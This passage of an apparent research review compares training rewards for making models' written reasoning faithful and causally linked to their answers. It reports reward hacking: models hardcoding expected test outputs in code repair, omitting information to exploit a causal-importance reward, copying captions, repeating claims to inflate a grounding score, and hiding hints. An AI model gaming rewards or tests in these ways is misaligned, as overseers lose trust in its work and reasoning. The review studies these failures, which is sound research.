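| Separate normalisation, all terms, fixed weights | 66.3 | 1.1 |
| Separate normalisation, all terms, adaptive weights | 67.2 | 1.7 |

Simply adding the reward terms together produced most of the improvement in consistency, lowering the contradiction rate by 21.9 points, compared with 24.4 for the full method. It lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Adaptive weights gave 0.8 points higher accuracy than fixed weights but slightly more contradictions. The consistency term alone gave the lowest contradiction rate.

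The comparison between addition and the full method is also uneven. According to its formula, the added reward includes consistency and box overlap but not the judge's grounding score. The full method therefore has an extra term and combines the terms differently, and either difference could explain its higher accuracy. A run that added all three extra scores with equal weights would separate the two explanations.

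The poor result from multiplication is harder to explain. Suppose a response has the right format and a box overlap of 0.6. If its answer is correct but contradicts its reasoning, it scores 0.53 under the additive reward and 0.3 under the multiplicative one. If its answer is wrong, it scores 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. Multiplication therefore gives a contradictory correct answer no more reward than a wrong one, which should discourage contradictions more strongly than addition does.

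Kancheti and colleagues blame combining the signals into one total, where they can cancel out. But Zhao and colleagues also rewarded an answer only when it was both correct and consistent with the reasoning, and this kept answers and reasoning in agreement. Their reward had no box term. In the multiplied version of *Faithful GRPO*, box overlap supplies half of the maximum reward, and it alone determines the update whenever no rollout is both correct and consistent. That may have weakened the incentive for consistency, although a single run can't rule out chance.

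### How much the answers improved

The full method raised average accuracy by two points over the answer reward alone. The table shows where the gain came from and includes the untrained model answering without written reasoning.

| Benchmark | Questions | Untrained, no reasoning (%) | Answer reward (%) | Full method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench 2D | 1,400 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| CV-Bench 3D | 1,200 | 83.8 | 85.9 | 87.0 |
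| MindCube | 1,000 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 49.3 |
| MMVP | 300 | 75.8 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| OmniSpatial | 1,500 | 45.2 | 40.9 | 44.8 |
| RealWorldQA | 765 | 69.0 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| SAT-Real | 150 | 63.1 | 67.0 | 65.7 |
| Average | – | 64.2 | 65.2 | 67.2 |

MindCube, which asks about scenes shown in several images, accounts for more than half of the average gain. Without it, the gain is about one point. The smaller model improved from 61.3% to 62.4%.

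Kancheti and colleagues conclude that faithful reasoning enables better answers. Their accuracy figures only weakly support this, because the paper gives one result per method and reports no repeated training runs. Zhao and colleagues found that results from the same base model varied strikingly between random seeds, sometimes more than they varied between training datasets. The MindCube gain of 7.6 points is too large to come from the choice of test questions alone, but a second training run might not reproduce it.

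The untrained model is hard to beat when it answers directly. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its average from 64.2% to 59.7%, so part of the gain from reinforcement learning was a recovery of this loss. On three of the seven benchmarks, the full method still did worse than the untrained model without reasoning. Five other models trained to reason about images averaged below 64.2%, including TreeVGR (62.4%) and ViGoRL-Spatial (62.3%), which ties its reasoning steps to image coordinates.

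### How much the reasoning improved

The average grounding score rose from 72.7% with the answer reward to 86.0% with the full method. On MindCube it rose from 37.3% to 60.1%, so about two in five visual claims there were still false. Training can end with a score below its minimum because the weights are capped, although Kancheti and colleagues call the minimums hard constraints. The 86.0% test average is below the 95% target, but the test used a different judge and also counted wrong answers.

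TreeVGR, which was trained with a reward for accurate boxes, had a grounding score of 81.9%, well above the answer-trained model's. Yet its reasoning contradicted its answers just as often as the answer-trained model's did, in 26.0% of responses. The rate for ViGoRL-Spatial was 16.2%. These models differ in their training data as well as their rewards, but TreeVGR's results show that a model can describe images fairly accurately and still give answers that contradict its reasoning.

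The contradiction rate combines right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often correct answers contradict their reasoning. For the full method, that share is at most about 2.6%, the figure if all its remaining contradictions came with correct answers. For the answer-trained model, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. That model's overall contradiction rate is 24.5% in the original abstract but 26.1% in the tables and in the abstract of the version Kancheti and colleagues published at COLM, a conference on language models.

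Using a different judge for testing strengthens the experiment, but there is little evidence that either judge is accurate. Kancheti and colleagues refer to a comparison with human annotations, but the appendix section they cite covers only the small model that checks final answers. That model agreed almost perfectly with GPT-5 (kappa = 0.997). The appendix gives no such figure for consistency or grounding.

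Consistency is probably the easier of the two to judge. Zhao and colleagues took responses from similar models and had three language models judge them. All three agreed on 89% to 94% of the responses, depending on the benchmark. They could still make the same mistakes, but ordinary disagreement between judges is too small to explain a fall from 26.1% to 1.7%.

The grounding score is less certain, partly because the paper describes its rules in two ways. In one description, the judge marks a repeated claim as incorrect unless it adds new evidence. In the printed instructions, the judge is told to accept a true claim even if it restates an earlier one, and elsewhere to skip pure repetition. If repeats count as true, a response with one true and one false claim can raise its score from 0.5 to 0.75 by stating the true one twice more. In one published response, the fully trained model states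 in four separate sentences that there are three giraffes. It may have learned this from the worked examples, which zoom in on a region step by step, but the repetition would still inflate the average.

### Whether the model needed its reasoning, or the image

Kancheti and colleagues never cut or changed the reasoning to see whether the answer changed. They also didn't report how well the finished model answers without writing any reasoning, a natural comparison given how well the untrained model did that way.

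Zhao and colleagues ran that test on five other reasoning models built from the same base model, inserting empty reasoning so that each model went straight to its answer. Across five benchmarks, no model lost more than 2.3 points of accuracy, and ViGoRL-Spatial improved on all five. Written reasoning evidently contributed little to accuracy on these tasks, but it may still influence the answers, since starting it with a misleading statement caused large drops in accuracy.

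The same study shows that a model may satisfy a consistency reward with very little reasoning. Zhao and colleagues combined the reward with training examples that included true and false captions, hoping that the model would learn to check captions against the image, but it learned to copy them. One test image showed carrot sticks between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, with a caption that called them celery sticks. The model repeated the caption as its entire reasoning and answered "celery sticks". The reasoning and answer were consistent, but neither showed any sign that the model had looked at the image. A grounding judge would have rejected this false claim, but it would have accepted a claim copied from a true caption.

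Giving a model blank images tests more directly whether it uses what it sees. In *ProSR*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave a version of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking fine-tuned on worked examples 480 spatial questions twice, once with the real images and once with blank ones of the same size. Training the model further on answer and format rewards raised its accuracy with blank images from 36.9% to 53.5%. The share of questions on which it gave the same answer with and without the image rose from 38.5% to 57.9%. The questions came from the same pool as the training data, so the model had probably learned which answers were likely for each kind of question.

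Li and colleagues then added a penalty for giving the same answer with and without the image if the model's uncertainty also rose and fell in a similar pattern as it reasoned in both cases. They also penalized uncertainty that rose again near the end of the reasoning. With both penalties, accuracy on blank images fell to 32.1%, while accuracy on real images rose from about 84% to 88% (calculated from the paper's breakdown). Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 69.3%, compared with 64.0% for the answer and format rewards.

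A model could reduce the blank-image penalty by behaving differently on blank images, which never appear in normal use. That would not explain why it also answered more questions correctly with real images. Kancheti and colleagues' model might pass the same test, since false descriptions of an image lowered its reward. But a model can also describe an image correctly by guessing well about what such images usually show.

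## Does the answer depend on the rewarded reasoning?

To find out whether a model used its written reasoning, researchers usually cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake into it or add a hint to the question, then see how the answer changes. Several teams have also turned such tests into rewards, with mixed results.

### Testing for causal use

In an early-answering test, the researcher cuts off the reasoning at some point and makes the model answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after a tenth of the reasoning, the rest did not determine it. But the first tenth may have determined it, with the rest spent on checking. If the answer changes, either the missing information or the unusual, broken-off text could have caused the change. To separate the two effects, a researcher can replace the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length.

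Another test inserts a mistake into the model's reasoning, such as an extra red cup in the count, and lets the model continue. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. The test counts both as cases where the reasoning didn't affect the answer.

The hint test counts how often a model's reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer, without changing the reasoning itself. Chua and Evans used a professor's suggestion as the hint. If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, it omits something that influenced the answer. But a mention doesn't show that the answer depends on the reasoning, because the model may copy the hint directly and also write about it.

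These tests can rank models differently. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. But when the researchers prevented each model from reading its reasoning as it answered, Qwen3-8B's answer probabilities shifted less than DeepSeek's. They treat this as a flaw in the blocking test, but their framework allows another explanation. In that framework, the properties behind the two tests are logically independent, so reasoning can include everything relevant from the question without being necessary for the answer.

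### Measuring causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a study from Stanford University, turn early answering into a score called Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). Suppose the reasoning is T tokens long. Let pₖ be the probability that the model gives its final answer if its reasoning stops after k tokens, and p_T the probability after the full reasoning. Then

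CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. For probabilities p and q with average m, it is

JS(p, q) = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 if the probabilities are equal and 1 if one is 0 and the other is 1.

The table gives invented probabilities of the answer "five" for three responses about the cups. Each response is cut at four points instead of at every token.

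| Reasoning | After part 1 | After part 2 | After part 3 | After part 4 | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the cups, then adds | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Favors five from the start | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Writes nothing useful, then guesses five in the last part | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.41 |

The second response scores close to zero because its reasoning hardly affects the answer. But the guess in the third response scores higher than the careful count. Its answer depends on the text because the last part states it, and CIR can't distinguish this from text that derives the answer.

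Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether another model can follow the reasoning. Yu and colleagues delete the stated answer and give the remaining text to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without:

SR = 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise

Reasoning that lists three red cups and two blue ones would score 1, because the reader can add them without the photograph. Reasoning that only says to count the cups of each colour and add them would score 0, because the reader needs the photograph to follow it. Neither measure checks whether the answer is right.

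### Causal use under answer-only training

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with an answer reward on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, so cutting the reasoning barely changed the answer. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, the model's entire reasoning was one sentence saying that the player needs to solve the puzzle. A Llama model trained on the same task wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions.

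Low causal use doesn't mean the model was guessing. The researchers also trained the model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, this version was on average 5.3 points more accurate than the one that wrote reasoning. It may have learned a reliable internal method or a statistical shortcut, and neither measure can distinguish the two. On the other tasks, writing out the reasoning gave an 18-point advantage.

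Answer-only training doesn't always weaken the link either. On tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, both measures reliably rose too. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. This supports the case for rewarding only the answer, at least on hard problems. Rewarding the answer also encourages a model to use its written work when it can't reach the answer without it, but not when it can learn to answer directly.

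### Adding the measures to the reward

Yu and colleagues then added one measure at a time to the answer reward:

R = answer + α × SR

R = answer + β × CIR

To save computation, the researchers calculated CIR at ten points in the reasoning. With weights of 1, each reward raised both measures, and final accuracy stayed close to that of answer-only training. Three more runs with the CIR reward gave similar final accuracy, although the answer-only model learned faster at first. A model could have raised SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but SR still rose when the researchers excluded paraphrases of the question from the calculation.

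Each reward also raised the other measure, which is better evidence than a rise in the rewarded measure alone. But a different team, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), got much worse results with the same two rewards in *CRoS*. They trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. They compared CIR and SR with rewards based on early answering and on inserted mistakes, and with a reward of their own. Their reward, CRoS, shuffles the reasoning steps without changing their content and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes. The trainer ranks the correct rollouts in each group by this score and adjusts their rewards accordingly.

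The table gives results for single attempts. A judge model decided whether the reasoning was sound. The share of flawed answers is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Training reward | Correct answers (%) | Correct with sound reasoning (%) | Flawed share of correct answers (%) | Reasoning mentions the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 15.3 | 57.5 | 20.2 |
| Answer | 44.2 | 18.8 | 57.5 | 18.8 |
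| With early answering | 33.6 | 16.2 | 51.8 | 4.8 |
| With inserted mistakes | 41.4 | 17.3 | 58.2 | 16.1 |
| With CIR | 34.0 | 14.3 | 57.9 | 10.7 |
| With SR | 40.9 | 15.3 | 62.6 | 13.3 |
| With CRoS | 45.8 | 19.4 | 57.6 | 34.0 |

Under the CIR reward, responses shrank to an average of 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under the answer reward, and only 30% explicitly derived their answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues explain that a model can exploit this kind of reward by omitting useful information, so that its answer is partly a guess and changes wherever the researcher cuts the reasoning. This resembles the third response in the CIR example. A model that corrects itself is less likely to follow a planted error, and under the reward for inserted mistakes, the share of responses with signs of self-correction fell from 18% to 12%.

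It is unclear why CIR worked better in the Stanford experiments. The models and puzzles differed, and only the *CRoS* experiments restricted the reward to correct answers.

Training with CRoS produced the most correct answers and the most mentions of hints, but the judge found flawed reasoning in practically the same share of correct answers as before training and with the answer reward alone. The model also gave in to hints more often than the answer-trained model (21.8% of cases compared with 13.9%) and declined fewer unanswerable questions. Shuffling may move the line that states the result away from the end, so the score could partly reward putting the answer last.

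### Supervised training before reinforcement learning

A few worked examples may do more than an extra reward to make a model's answer depend on its reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on step-by-step explanations of solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini, but not on the final answers. Then they applied reinforcement learning with only the answer reward.

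| Worked examples | CIR after training | SR after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off near 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. Both measures kept rising during reinforcement learning, so an answer reward can strengthen causal use once the model has a workable way of reasoning. The 40-task experiment is consistent with this, since tasks with high scores before training tended to have high scores after it. Uesato and colleagues also found that models first trained on human solutions made few reasoning errors, whichever reward followed.

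The examples may have taught the model how to solve the puzzles as well as how to write about them, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show that causal use of the reasoning leads to better answers. Fine-tuning by itself has also done little to improve faithfulness. According to Pan and colleagues, a 2024 study tried fine-tuning, examples in the prompt and direct changes to a model's activations, and all three brought only marginal gains that did not carry over to other benchmarks.

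Jia, Benton and Easley keep the reward the same but change how the model learns from it. In their most consistent method, only the positions of the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the change in the model's weights. They tested it on code repair, where a model could pass the visible tests by storing the expected outputs in a table. Models trained with and without the method learned this trick, and success on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%. The table often appeared in the reasoning of the model trained with the method, but almost never in the other model's. In a separate mathematics experiment, the method did not make a model less likely to follow wrong hints, but when the model followed one, the hint appeared in its reasoning about 90% of the time.

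### Reasoning that other models can continue

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, reward reasoning that leads other models to the same answer. Their method, REMUL, cuts each response's reasoning after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines. Three "listener" models receive the question and each fragment, continue the reasoning and answer. The reward is the number of these nine answers that match the original one. It doesn't depend on whether the original answer is correct, so a wrong answer earns the full 9 if the listeners reproduce it all nine times.

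The listeners can match an answer by solving the question themselves. The reward therefore shows that the reasoning doesn't mislead other models, but not that the original model needed it to reach its answer. The researchers tested that separately by adding hints, making the model answer early and inserting mistakes into its reasoning.

They trained Qwen3-14B on 1,250 questions and tested it on four sets of logic questions and puzzles. The table gives average changes from the untrained model. The last two columns are scores from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the answer depends more on the reasoning.

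| Training | Accuracy (points) | Hint mentions (points) | Early answering | Inserted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching reward only | −3.2 | +4.1 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| Correctness reward only | +2.8 | −2.3 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| Both rewards added | −1.5 | −2.2 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reward for mentioning hints | −4.9 | +12.6 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| REMUL (matching, then correct answers) | +1.8 | +2.5 | +0.03 | +0.03 |

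The matching reward made the model mention hints more often but lowered its accuracy. Adding a correctness reward left both worse than before training. Sivakumaran and colleagues conclude that the two rewards conflict, and their training curves show correctness stagnating when they combined them. Their formula may be partly responsible:

R = number of matches + 3 × correct

The researchers describe the two rewards as equal, but matching can contribute three times as much as correctness. A wrong answer with nine matches earns 9, while a correct one with five matches earns 8. The researchers don't report results with other weights.

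REMUL trains the two properties separately to recover the lost accuracy. It first applies reinforcement learning with the matching reward, then fine-tunes a small set of additional weights on correct answers, without training on the reasoning, and merges these weights into the model. This restored the accuracy and kept more than half of the gain in hint mentions. A second model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, gained 1.5 points in accuracy and 2.5 in hint mentions. The fine-tuning may also teach a model to give the correct answer when its reasoning points elsewhere, which could explain why REMUL scores lower for causal use than the matching reward alone.

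The gains in hint mentions are small. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the rate rose from 56.7% (34 of 60 cases) to 59.3% (35 of 59). On the first-order logic questions of FOLIO, it rose from 63 of 100 cases to 64 of 99. Only ZebraLogicBench, a set of logic puzzles, had more than 1,000 cases, and its gain of 2.8 points could still be due to chance. The researchers detected mentions by searching for phrases such as "you think" and "I agree", which can appear without any admission that the hint changed the answer. REMUL also made the model switch to the suggested answer slightly more often, in 41.8% of cases instead of 38.6%.

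The consistent gains on early answering and inserted mistakes are more persuasive, because the reward did not target either test. The paper describes the early-answering score in terms of accuracy, so a less accurate model might score higher for that reason alone. This could explain some of the gain from the matching reward, but not REMUL's gain, because REMUL's accuracy rose.

### Rewarding a decision for depending on its reasoning

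In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) found no measurable benefit from a reward for causal use. They gave Qwen3-8B the beginning of a group conversation and had it decide whether an assistant should stay silent or speak now, for example to correct a factual error. Speaking was the correct choice in about 13% of cases. They scored the decisions with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for speaking and silence, giving both equal weight.

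Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, and its macro-F1 was 0.096. With reasoning, that error rate fell to 23.2% and macro-F1 rose to 0.536. Disturbing the reasoning in any way could therefore change a decision just by pushing the model back towards always speaking.

The reward was

R = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

where dependence is 1 if cutting the reasoning short changes the decision, and 0 if it doesn't. A correct decision earned 1.3 if it depended on the rest of the reasoning and 1 if it did not.

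Mendi and Bent tested whether the content of the reasoning mattered. In the model before reinforcement learning, keeping only the first half of the reasoning changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing all of it with neutral filler changed 40.3%. This 12.6-point difference shows that the content had some effect. But the reward did not depend on this comparison, so a model could earn the bonus if its decision depended on the presence of reasoning, whatever the reasoning said. Almost all the changes were from silence to speaking, so the bonus was probably also easier to earn when the model stayed silent.

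The table shows the effect of content, in points, after training with and without the bonus. Mendi and Bent ran each version three times.

| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 |
| Correct decision with dependence bonus | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 |

No run exceeded the original model's 12.6 points. Runs with the bonus did better on average, but runs without it differed from one another by as much as 18 points. If Mendi and Bent had done only the second run of each version, they would have found an apparent benefit of 18 points, and if they had done only the third, a loss of 4.7. The quality of the decisions barely changed, with a macro-F1 of 0.520 for the plain reward and 0.500 and 0.549 for two versions of the bonus.

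The weak training signal may have contributed to this result. The eight rollouts for a conversation usually agreed, so about 15 of every 16 groups produced no advantage. Larger groups and more varied sampling reduced that share to about 3 in 16 but didn't improve the decisions. Mendi and Bent don't report causal use for that run.

### Why the studies disagree

Written reasoning can help more with some tasks than with others. A model rotating a grid of numbers or solving a logic puzzle can write down intermediate results and use them. Deciding whether to speak is a choice between two options, with no comparable steps to work through. Two people labelled the model's stated reason for its decision, using five categories and a "none" option, and agreed on only 38.3% of 120 cases.

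| Study | What earns the extra reward | Main test of causal use | Repeated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues | CIR or SR | CIR and SR | Three more runs with CIR, to check accuracy |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues | Other models reach the same answer | Hints, early answering, inserted mistakes | None reported |
| Mendi and Bent | Cutting the reasoning changes the decision | Half the reasoning compared with filler | Three runs for each reward |

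The choice of measure also affects the result. Without the filler comparison, Mendi and Bent could have counted every changed decision as evidence that the reasoning affected the answer. CIR has no such control, so the Stanford gains may partly come from the model needing some text, whatever its content, before it can answer. This doesn't fully explain the gains, because SR rose at the same time, and SR requires text from which another model can work out an answer.

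The Stanford study also tested its models with the measures it had rewarded, which can be misleading. When Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded hint mentions, mentions rose by 12.6 points, but both other tests showed that the answers depended less on the reasoning. In the training run that Google analysed, scoring the reasoning also changed what the model mentioned without removing the behavior. REMUL's smaller gains are more credible in this respect because they appeared on tests that were not part of the reward.

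Mendi and Bent's repeated runs are a reason to treat the other results with caution, although variation between runs may be smaller on other tasks. A gain of 2.5 points from one training run could disappear in the next. Three runs are also too few to rule out a modest benefit from the dependence bonus. Their result shows that this reward did not work reliably, but other rewards of this kind might still work.

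### Depending on bad reasoning

Even if a reward for causal use worked completely, the model's reasoning could still be bad. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues publish examples from a task that asks for the smallest number of swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. The model trained with the CIR reward said that it would start a list with 0, then wrote one that began with 992, and answered 557. The model trained with the SR reward worked on the string 11111000000. It said that two possible patterns both needed ten swaps and concluded that the answer was −1 because the numbers were equal. Three swaps are enough if any two digits can change places. The reasoning clearly explains how it reaches −1, so another model could follow it to the same wrong answer.

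Making the answer depend more on the written reasoning can also make a model easier to mislead. *Supplementary Material for On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* describes tests that began a model's reasoning with a false statement about an image, such as that a lamp was not above a table. Two models, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, often followed the statement to the wrong answer, and the probability they gave to the correct option fell close to zero. SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial kept relatively high probabilities on the correct option, often by disregarding the inserted reasoning. A reward for following the written reasoning would favor the models that were misled. When the researchers added a "but" after the false statement, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 moved much of their probability back to the correct option, so they had still been able to find the right answer.
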